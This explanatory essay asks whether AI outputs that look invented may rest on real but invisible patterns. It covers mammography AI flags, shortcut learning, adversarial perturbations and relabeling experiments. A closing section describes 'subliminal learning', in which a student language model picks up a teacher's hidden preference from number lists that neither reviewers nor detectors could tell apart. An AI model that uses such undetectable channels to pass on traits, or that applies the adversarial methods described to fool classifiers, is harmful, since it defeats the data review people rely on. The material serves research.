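# Do some AI fabrications rest on real patterns that people cannot see?

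## What a fabrication is and what a predictive feature is

A fabrication, or hallucination, is an output that an AI model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by any evidence available to the person judging it. Familiar examples are the references and court cases that chatbots invent. Models that read images can similarly report an object or a disease that nobody else can find in the picture. Many of these outputs are simply errors. But computers can also detect statistical patterns that people cannot see, so an output that looks invented may occasionally rest on a pattern that predicts the truth.

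A mammogram from Norway shows how hard it can be to tell a fabrication from a predictive feature. Two radiologists in the national screening program, BreastScreen Norway, independently read a woman's images as negative. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) later ran two AI models on the stored images. One model marked a spot in one of the two views of the left breast and gave it a high risk score. The other model did not mark that spot. Four years after the mammogram, the program found a 12-millimeter invasive cancer at that spot. Two radiologists then reviewed the old images, knowing where the cancer had appeared, and still found nothing there.

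The one woman's flag cannot show whether the first model had detected anything, because it was picked out in hindsight from a large number of flags. The same research group also studied flags that were not followed by cancer. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 mammograms that both models had ranked in the riskiest 5% and both screening radiologists had read as normal, with no cancer diagnosed within six years. Most of the marks were on specks of calcium, which the reviewing radiologists usually judged harmless.

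### False and unsupported

The word "hallucination" combines two judgments about an output, that it is false and that it has no support the judge can see.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the confusion over the term "hallucination". Researchers in machine translation first used it for translations that were disconnected from the source sentence. Researchers in summarization then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if that part was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the term increasingly came to mean fluent but false statements.

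Both meanings are still in use, sometimes within one definition. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards institute, prefers the word "confabulation" and applies it both to false content and to output that diverges from the prompt or other input. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, counts a statement as a hallucination if no training example supports it, "despite the factual correctness of the output". *HalluScore* (2026), a test of question answering, defines hallucination as generating "an unsupported real-world fact", yet its annotators apply the label "factual hallucination" to answers that contradict verified sources. In medical imaging, *DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the definition and recommended reserving "hallucination" for realistic-looking content that is false when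 compared with a reference scan. Two teams that report hallucination rates may therefore be counting different things.

Whether a statement is true and whether a source supports it are separate questions. Suppose a model summarizes a news article that reports that Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature but does not mention his nationality. If the summary names Fosse as the winner, the statement is true and supported. If it adds that he is Norwegian, the statement is true but the article does not support it. If it names Haruki Murakami as the winner, the statement is false and unsupported. A false statement can also have support from a source that exists and that anyone can look up. In February 2025, as Shao recounts in *New sources of inaccuracy* (2025), Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

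Support, unlike truth, depends on what evidence the judge has. A reader with an encyclopedia would quickly find support for Fosse's nationality. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and when someone asks where Holmes lives, it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call the answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies factual question answering might not, because the answer is true. Liu and colleagues conclude that nobody should call an output a hallucination before specifying the reference that settles what is true, the information the model had, and the rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Under their definition, only false claims count as hallucinations, and claims that nobody can check are labeled "unknown".

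The radiologists could see nothing to support the Norwegian mark. It was correct if it meant that a cancer would turn up at that spot. If it meant that a cancer was already there, we don't know whether it was correct, because no one took a tissue sample at the time.

### Features and shortcuts

If such a mark does have support, it must lie in the numbers that make up the image. Models of this kind learn from training data, a collection of examples that each pair an input with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. For a mammogram, the label might be "cancer" or "no cancer". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as a function from inputs to real numbers. This includes any number a computer can calculate from an image, such as its average brightness, the count of bright specks in it, or a score for how furry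 the animal in it looks.

Some features help to predict the label and most do not. To make this exact, write x for the input and y for its label, with y = +1 for cancer and y = −1 for no cancer, and scale the feature f so that it averages zero across the population with a variance of one. For a positive number ρ (rho), the feature is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E stands for the average over the population. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever feature and label point the same way, so the average measures how consistently they agree. A feature that consistently points the wrong way is no worse, because flipping its sign makes it useful.

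Suppose a faint texture appears in 35 of 50 mammograms from women with cancer and in 15 of 50 from women without. Let f(x) be +1 where the texture is present and −1 where it is absent, and let the label y be +1 for cancer and −1 for no cancer. Texture and label agree in 70 images and disagree in 30, so the average of y · f(x) is (70 − 30)/100, or 0.4. A model that calls every textured image a cancer will be right 35 times and wrong 15 times, and it will have used the same feature each time. A feature's usefulness is measured across a population, so a particular prediction can be false even when the feature behind it is genuine.

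This definition does not require that people be able to perceive the feature, and neither does training. Ilyas and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier will use any feature that helps reduce its error, including non-robust features. A change to the input too small for people to notice can destroy or reverse the link between a non-robust feature and the label.

A feature that is useful in one collection of images may not be useful in the next. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term "shortcut" its standard meaning, which is a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. The paper's simplest demonstration is a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom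 left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used at least three features to tell them apart: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. It used position, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

Standard testing would not have caught this. Developers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so the test set has the same quirks as the training set, and all three rules pass. Telling the rules apart requires data that differ from the training set in some systematic way.

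Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical version of the same failure. A model detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals, then did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. By the definition above, the token was a useful feature in those hospitals, even though it had nothing to do with lungs. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, list further examples, including a dataset in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip-fracture labels with perfect accuracy. They also narrow the definition slightly by requiring that the signal be non-causal and irrelevant to the task.

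The boundary is not always that clear. A model that recognizes cows by the grass under them fails when a cow stands on a beach, but cows do spend much of their time on grass, so the pattern is not a mistake in the dataset. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that people may want a medical model to improve on human performance, so a rule is not a shortcut just because no radiologist uses it.

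### Counting right and wrong flags

In medical testing, researchers check whether a flag was right by comparing it with a reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines this as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. For a mammogram, it may be a tissue sample or several years of follow-up without a cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to bias in such studies, notes that perfect reference standards are rare, yet researchers assume the standard is 100% accurate and attribute every disagreement to an error in the test.

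A false positive is a case that the model flags but that is negative by the reference standard at the time of judgment. The mark on the Norwegian mammogram was a false positive when judged against that year's screening result, but the same mark was a true positive when judged against the diagnosis four years later.

Even a good test can produce many false positives. In Norway, about 8 of every 1,000 screening examinations involve a cancer. The program finds about 6 of these at screening, and the other 2 are found before the next round. Suppose a model flags the 50 examinations with the highest scores, and 6 of them are cancers. The other 44, or 88%, are false positives. This is close to the real proportion. Martiniussen and colleagues report that slightly less than 90% of the mammograms in the top 5% of scores do not represent cancer.

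Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly leaves unflagged. The model does not flag 948 of the 992 examinations without cancer, so its specificity is about 96%. Yet 44 of its 50 flags are wrong, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer. Most women whom radiologists call back are also cancer-free. The Norwegian program calls back about 33 women per 1,000 for further tests and finds cancer in about 6 of them. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that a test's specificity varies with the setting, the patients and the definition of the reference standard.

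It also depends on where one draws the line between a high score and a low one. The AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on that choice. It is the chance that the model gives a random person with the condition a higher score than a random person without it. Suppose two women with cancer score 0.9 and 0.4, and three women without cancer score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model correctly ranks five of the six possible pairs of a woman with cancer and a woman without (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that only the order of the scores counts. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although a doctor who took the new numbers literally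 would treat almost nobody. They also hold that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful in practice. An AUC well above 0.5 is good evidence that the scores carry information about the condition in that population, but a patient cannot tell from it whether her own flag is right.

### Three questions about an output that looks invented

Whether a fabrication rests on something real is therefore more than one question. The first is whether a pattern exists at all, and answering it requires a comparison group. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system gave its top score to 41.9% of the earlier mammograms of women whose cancer was later found by screening, compared with 9.1% of mammograms from women with a negative result. That is a real difference. In a Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and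 AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) examined mammograms that had preceded a cancer diagnosis by up to two years. Among the 82 in which radiologists could find no abnormality worth pursuing even in retrospect, the AI gave 11 (13.4%) a score of 50 or more out of 100. The share was also 13.4% in a reference population without breast cancer, so those 11 high scores are not evidence that the AI detected cancer early.

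A pattern that predicts well may be an artifact, meaning that the instrument, dataset or model produced it rather than the thing under study. The hospital token, for example, predicted pneumonia well until the X-rays came from somewhere else. A high AUC on familiar data cannot rule out artifacts, so someone has to test whether the prediction still holds with a different hospital, scanner or population.

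A real pattern does not guarantee that a particular output is true. A mammogram in the top 5% of the Norwegian scores was more than ten times as likely to show a cancer as the average one, but most of those flags were still wrong. An output can also be true by chance. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 tries.

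## Training on images that look mislabeled to people

To find out whether a model relies on patterns that people cannot see, researchers have to separate those patterns from everything people can see. Ilyas and colleagues did this with ordinary photographs, using adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input computed to alter a model's answer. They built a training set in which every label looked wrong to a person, yet a new model trained on it could still recognize many of the objects in normal photographs.

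### How an adversarial perturbation works

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, and an image classifier turns those numbers into a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "deer" or "truck". A computer can calculate whether raising or lowering each number slightly would increase the "deer" score. To make the classifier label a photograph of a cat as a deer, an attacker changes every number slightly in the direction that increases that score, recalculates, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. Whenever the total change exceeds a set limit, the attacker scales it back. Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent. If the limit is low enough, the finished picture looks the same as the original to a person, but the classifier labels it a deer.

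The limit on the changes can be very low. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues allowed a total change of 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over the photograph, that is about 0.009 per number, or roughly 2 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Attacks of this size cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 95% to zero.

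Ilyas and colleagues argued that many perturbations alter features that do predict the right class in ordinary photographs. If so, the altered photograph of a cat does contain something associated with deer. This would also explain why a perturbation computed for one model often fools others, since models trained separately on similar photographs would tend to learn the same features. Many researchers had instead treated this weakness as a flaw in the models. A classifier might have fitted accidents in its training data, or it might behave erratically on any input unlike those it was trained on. A perturbation would then reflect only the quirks of the model it was computed for.

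### When a useful feature is fragile

The average of y · f(x) shows how useful a feature f is on unaltered inputs. Now suppose that an attacker may add a perturbation δ to each input x, chosen from a set Δ of permitted changes. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for a positive number γ (gamma), if

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

The attacker picks the most damaging permitted change for each input, and the average of these worst cases must still be at least γ. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but does not meet this condition for any γ of zero or more. Its worst-case average is therefore negative, so under attack it points toward the wrong answer.

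This example, simplified from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), shows how a feature can be both highly predictive and easy to reverse. A computer has to work out a label y, which is either 1 or −1, from 100 measurements. Each measurement averages 0.3y, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. Because the noise is much larger than the signal, the sign of a single measurement gives the right label only about 62% of the time.

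Averaging all 100 measurements cancels most of the noise. The standard deviation falls to 1/√100, or 0.1, while the mean stays at 0.3y. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker then shifts every measurement by 0.6 toward the wrong class. Each shift is smaller than the measurement's own noise, so no single measurement looks odd. But because the shifts all go in the same direction, the average moves from 0.3y to −0.3y, and its sign is now wrong about 99.9% of the time. Under the definitions, the average has a usefulness of about 0.95 and a worst-case usefulness of about −0.95 once it is rescaled to a variance of one.

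A photograph has thousands of numbers rather than 100, and each may hint at the class far too faintly for people to notice. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh looked for such features in simple linear models that tell trucks from frogs. The individual features that were easiest to disrupt were also poor predictors. Combining many of them was one way he obtained a feature that was useful but easy to disrupt, much as in the example with 100 measurements.

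Tsipras and colleagues also gave their computer one measurement that equals y 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to reverse. A model that uses only this measurement is 95% accurate with or without an attack. The researchers proved that any model with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered data gets at most 19% right under attack. Collecting more data does not help, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy comes from the data themselves.

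Developers can use adversarial training to discourage a model from using fragile features. At each step, they alter the training images as harmfully as the limit allows, then train the model on the altered images to produce what is called a robust model. On CIFAR-10, the robust model that Ilyas and colleagues trained correctly classified 90.8% of unaltered photographs, compared with 95.3% for an ordinary model, but it still classified 70.9% correctly when the photographs were altered to fool it.

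### The relabeling experiment

The example with 100 measurements shows only that useful, non-robust features are possible. To test whether real photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on photographs with correct labels.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target class, such as "deer" for a photograph of a cat.
3. They perturbed the photograph, within the limit, to make the classifier report a deer.
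4. They gave the perturbed photograph, which still looked like a cat, the label "deer".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pairs alone.
6. They tested the new classifier on untouched photographs with correct labels.

If the perturbations had worked only because of quirks in the first classifier, the second would have learned those quirks, which don't help in classifying unaltered photographs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 should then have been about 10%, the same as guessing.

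The researchers chose the target classes in two ways. In random relabeling, each photograph got a target at random. In fixed relabeling, every class moved to the next one on the list, so all cats became "deer" and all dogs became "frog". They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine animal classes. The classifiers got the following shares of untouched test photographs right:

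| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random relabeling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed relabeling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Fixed relabeling gave lower scores than random relabeling but better evidence. After random relabeling, the photographs labeled "deer" show animals and vehicles of every kind, so their visible content is almost unrelated to the label. The perturbation might still add faint, visible deer features, and the new classifier could learn from those. After fixed relabeling, every photograph labeled "deer" shows a cat, and any faint deer features could hardly outweigh the visible cat features. A classifier that learned from what people can see would call cats "deer" and get nearly every test photograph wrong, so the 43.7% score cannot have come from visible features.

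Ilyas and colleagues checked this by grading the same classifier against the shifted labels, so that "deer" counted as the right answer for a cat. It got only 16.2% right. They also repeated the experiment with perturbations computed for a robust model, which makes little use of fragile features. The new classifier did learn the visible content, scoring 65.5% against the shifted labels and 5.8% against the true ones.

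The result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected by another team, so it was not due to a lucky test set. The classifiers scored 55% on it after random relabeling and 44% after fixed relabeling. The researchers also trained five different network designs on the relabeled photographs and found that the effect does not depend on using the same type of network twice. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also the ones that the original perturbations fooled most often, as we would expect if the models share features.

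A classifier that labels a perturbed image of a cat "deer" is wrong, and a person looking at the image will find nothing to support the label. But the label rests on a pattern that helps identify real deer. In this experiment, the pattern was in the image because the researchers had added it.

### Leaked features and learning from mistakes

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh measured how much of the result could come from robust features, which are roughly the ones people can see. He took ten provably robust features, one for each CIFAR-10 class, and trained a simple classifier on the relabeled photographs using only those features. After random relabeling, it got 23.5% of the untouched test photographs right, more than twice the rate of guessing. Some of the 63.3% in the original experiment therefore probably came from visible features. Goh called his figure a weak lower bound, since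 more complex robust features might account for more of the accuracy. His figure is close to the 25.2% that Ilyas and colleagues got from random relabeling with a robust model. After fixed relabeling, Goh's classifier scored only 6.81%, worse than guessing. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version.

Another objection is that the perturbations may be unnecessary. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a classifier briefly on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% accuracy. He ran it on the 50,000 training photographs, replaced their labels with its predictions, and threw out every photograph it had classified correctly. That left 18,768 unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels. A new classifier trained only on these got 49.7% of the test photographs right.

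Wallace argued that both experiments are cases of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its answers. The labels contain some of the first model's knowledge even when every label is wrong. In another of his tests, a digit-reading network labeled pictures of clothing with digits, and a second network trained on those pictures learned to read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

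The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that something passes from the first model to the second, but held that it must be a set of useful features. A half-trained classifier may associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse in a meadow "frog". A new model trained on that label will also associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. If the first model's features were useless on ordinary photographs, copying them would not help. I think both readings imply that a set of entirely false answers can contain information about the true ones.

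### Perturbations that teach nothing

Some perturbations carry no useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran observed that ordinary attacks tend to pick up real features. For instance, planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer. To avoid this, he computed perturbations that pushed one classifier toward the target class while ensuring that ten others, trained on the same photographs, still labeled the image correctly.

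These perturbations fooled the intended classifier 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary ones. But they made a newly trained classifier output the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabeling experiment with two ways of limiting the size of the change. With his perturbations, the new classifiers got 2.5% and 2.8% of untouched photographs right, because they had learned the visible content and labeled cats "deer".

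Ordinary perturbations gave accuracies of 23.7% and 33.2% in the same tests, well below the original 43.7%. In the test that gave 23.7%, the classifier matched the shifted labels more often (40.4%) than the true ones. Hidden features can therefore outweigh visible ones in training, depending on how the attacker computes the perturbation.

Nakkiran also built a task that, in his view, has no fragile features. A network had to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and withstands very large perturbations. The network he trained was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had memorized even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer on almost every test image.

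Engstrom and colleagues accepted these findings. They wrote that they had meant to claim only that many adversarial perturbations exploit useful features, not that all do, and that removing the flaws from models would therefore not remove the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not fool other models and are not useful for training new ones, which fits the idea that shared features explain both effects when they occur.

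The formal definition of non-robust features held up less well. Nakkiran considers it empty because every dataset has non-robust features by that definition. Goh showed one way this can happen. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, although all of its predictive power comes from the robust part. Engstrom and colleagues conceded this point, but the experiment does not have the same weakness. An attack on such a mixture would change only the useless part, so a classifier trained after fixed relabeling would tie the useful part to the wrong class.

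### Telling features from adversarial bugs

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, addressed this dispute by measuring whether perturbations change features of the data or are "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular model. They trained four more copies of the attacked model, identical except for their random starting values. Such copies usually learn similar features but should not have the same blind spots.

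The measure compares the four copies' average output on the original photograph with their average output on the perturbed one. Each output is a list of probabilities, one per class, and the Jensen–Shannon distance measures how much two such lists differ. The researchers divide this distance by the typical distance between the outputs for unaltered photographs of the two classes. If the attack makes the attacked model classify a cat as a deer, a value of 1 means that the perturbation changes the copies' output as much as replacing the cat with a real deer typically would. A value near 0 means that their output hardly changes, so the perturbation is a bug of the attacked model.

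To check the measure, the team randomly flipped, cropped and slightly rotated perturbed photographs and varied their colors. They had made the same kinds of changes to the photographs during training, which encourages a model to rely on features that survive them. With ordinary perturbations, the attacked model still assigned the target class 95.1% of the time. With perturbations designed, as in Nakkiran's method, to leave the other copies unaffected, it assigned that class only 3.9% of the time and the original class 85.7% of the time.

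Crawford and colleagues found a similar contrast when they replicated the relabeling experiment. Ordinary perturbations gave scores of 62.0% for random relabeling and 33.4% for fixed relabeling. Perturbations that did not fool the other copies gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

Bugs make up a larger share of successful attacks when the attack is weaker. When the attacker could change each color value by only 1 step out of 255, most attacks failed, and 64.3% of the successful ones scored below 0.10 on the measure. At 8 steps, nearly all attacks succeeded and only 0.2% scored that low. It seems to take less change to find a bug than to alter a feature, but attackers allowed larger changes mostly alter features. Crawford and colleagues caution that there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds, and that the measure may not work for models that vary a lot between training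 runs.

Agreement among the copies can show that more than one model learned a pattern, but not that the pattern has anything to do with deer. All the copies learned from the same photographs, so a quirk of that collection would influence every one of them.

### Parts of real objects or shortcuts

Researchers still dispute whether these features concern the objects themselves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a truly useful feature should help under many kinds of training, not only when a model learns from labels. They used another of Ilyas and colleagues' dataset designs rather than the relabeled photographs. In this design, a computer alters one photograph until a classifier represents it internally much as it represents a second photograph, then gives it the second photograph's label. The altered images mainly carry non-robust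 features if the classifier is an ordinary one, and robust features if it is a robust one.

Li and colleagues trained models on these images with labels and with three methods that need no labels. One method matches altered copies of the same image, another fills in hidden patches, and the third removes added noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy from training on the altered images by the accuracy from training on normal photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. Perturbations transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

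Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner has suggested that such features may be artifacts. The relabeling result still holds despite the low ratios, because the features predicted the labels of untouched photographs. But a method that learns without labels has to capture much of what is in an image, and these features evidently contribute little to that, so they may distinguish cats from deer without describing either animal.

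Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, offered a more favorable account. A fragile feature could be a quirk of the dataset or a small part of something visible, such as a cat's whiskers. To find out which, they trained classifiers on relabeled photographs, so that only non-robust features were useful, and tested them on images altered so that only robust features were useful. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, classifiers trained after fixed relabeling should do worse than guessing on this test.

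On nine animal classes, they got between 21.8% and 24.4% right, about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, they got between 11.1% and 14.3% right, where guessing gives 10%. Some fragile features seem to belong to visible parts of animals, but the CIFAR-10 scores are too close to chance to show that most of them do.

### Whether people can read adversarial images

If fragile features sometimes overlap with visible ones, people might be able to guess what a model will report. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments with five sets of images. Some were nonsense patterns that a classifier labeled as familiar objects, and others were pictures with alterations that changed the classifier's answer. Participants chose between the classifier's label and one or more alternatives, rather than naming what they saw. They picked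 the classifier's label more often than chance, even for patterns that earlier researchers had described as unrecognizable.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalyzed these data and ran five further experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (eLife, 2020). They found that people and classifiers agreed much less, and less consistently, than Zhou and Firestone had reported. The agreement depended on which images the researchers selected and which alternatives they offered, and there was none for images generated by some well-known methods.

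The two studies show that whether people can see anything in an image depends partly on the question they are asked. Someone who would never call a pattern a baseball without prompting may still choose "baseball" over another label. Neither study applies directly to the relabeling experiment, whose perturbations are too faint for people to notice.

### Fragile features without an attacker

Most images given to models outside the laboratory have not been tampered with. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examined whether non-robust features can also mislead a model on such images. It identified a group of unaltered test photographs on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, and attributed the ordinary models' errors to non-robust features.

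Medical images also contain such features. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabeling experiment on five collections of small medical images. Classifiers trained only on perturbed, relabeled images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. But the team relabeled the images at random, so some of this accuracy may come from the kind of leakage Goh measured.

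Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary models with robust ones. On the tissue slides, the ordinary model was 88.55% accurate and the robust model 76.08%, so fragile features appeared to add about 12 percentage points. When both models were tested on images with blur, noise, altered contrast or heavier compression, the ordinary model fell to 24.89% and the robust one to 45.78%. On retinal scans, the ordinary model fell from 82.90% to 27.72%, and the robust one from 72.60% to 60.90%. On degraded chest X-rays, however, the robust model had no advantage, and even the classifier trained only on fragile features continued to do well. The researchers degraded the images artificially and did not test scans from other hospitals.

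## Number lists that pass a trait from one language model to another

Text can also carry patterns that readers do not notice. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preference for an animal by training on lists of numbers that the other model wrote. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in 2026. As in the relabeling experiment, a person looking at the training data would not guess what a model could learn from it. But the new classifiers in the relabeling experiment were trained from scratch, whereas the number lists pass on the preference mainly to models closely related to the one that wrote them.

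### How the experiment works

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that starts with two copies of one chat model. The researchers give one copy, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions) stating that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it thousands of times to continue a short list of three-digit numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.

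The second copy, the student, never receives the prompt about cats. The researchers fine-tune it on the remaining lists, which means they train it further until it tends to write similar numbers. They then ask the student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways and count how often it names a cat.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning can shift a student's preferences even when the data comes from a model with no special preference. A change in the student's answers therefore does not by itself show that anything came from the teacher. To account for this possibility, Cloud and colleagues trained control students on numbers from a copy of the teacher without the prompt.

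In the original experiment with OpenAI's models, student models named owls more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. With Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download, Cloud and colleagues found the effect only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment on downloadable models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in the original. It confirmed the effect in Qwen, found a smaller one in Google's Gemma, and found almost none in Mistral's Ministral. The largest changes involved politicians. Qwen students whose teacher had a prompt about Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers,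 compared with 0.06% for the control students. But Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. Training also disrupted the answers more generally, and only about half of the Qwen students' replies to the animal questions were valid, compared with 99% for the controls.

### Searching the lists for the signal

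Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to find the trait in the lists. They also placed lists in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait without training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that neither method worked. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from a control teacher's, but its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Both teachers favored numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678.

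The lists must differ, because students trained on them differ. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to a small number of positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. When they excluded those positions from training, students no longer picked up the trait. Shuffling the numbers across a teacher's replies also greatly reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that the order of the numbers matters in those models.

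In smaller models, much of the signal is just an excess of certain numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a teacher's replies, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. Students trained on the artificial lists showed 40% to 92% of the usual effect in three versions of Pythia-160M, a small research model, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B models. Anyone could have found the excess in Pythia's lists by counting, but nothing about the numbers would have suggested an animal.

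### Why related weights matter

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The theoretical argument of Cloud and colleagues assumes that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that a small amount of training then gives the teacher its trait. Because the same weights help to produce all of a model's outputs, this training also slightly changes the number lists that the teacher writes. When a student learns to match those lists, the first adjustment to its weights tends to move them toward the teacher's.

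To see why, write d for the change in the teacher's weights and J for the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. For a small d, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is a small positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is proportional to

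dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²,

which is a square and so cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs that the student is copying. If d was itself a small training step toward the trait, a positive overlap means that the student also moves toward the trait.

Suppose a teacher model and its student start with the same two weights, a and b. Each model's number output is a + b, and its liking for cats is a. Training the teacher to like cats raises a by 0.1, which also raises the teacher's number output by 0.1. The student could match that output by changing either weight, but ordinary training raises both by 0.05. The student's liking for cats therefore rises by 0.05, although it trained only on numbers. In an unrelated model, liking for cats might equal a − b, so the same training would leave it unchanged.

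*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof guarantees this only for the first training step, while real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits with the ten outputs. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

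Across 100 runs, the student then read an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. About 78% of its training steps pointed very slightly toward better digit reading. When the researchers removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights. Tang and colleagues did find some, but it was much weaker. They compared the probability that a student would name the teacher's animal with the same probability in control students:

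| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

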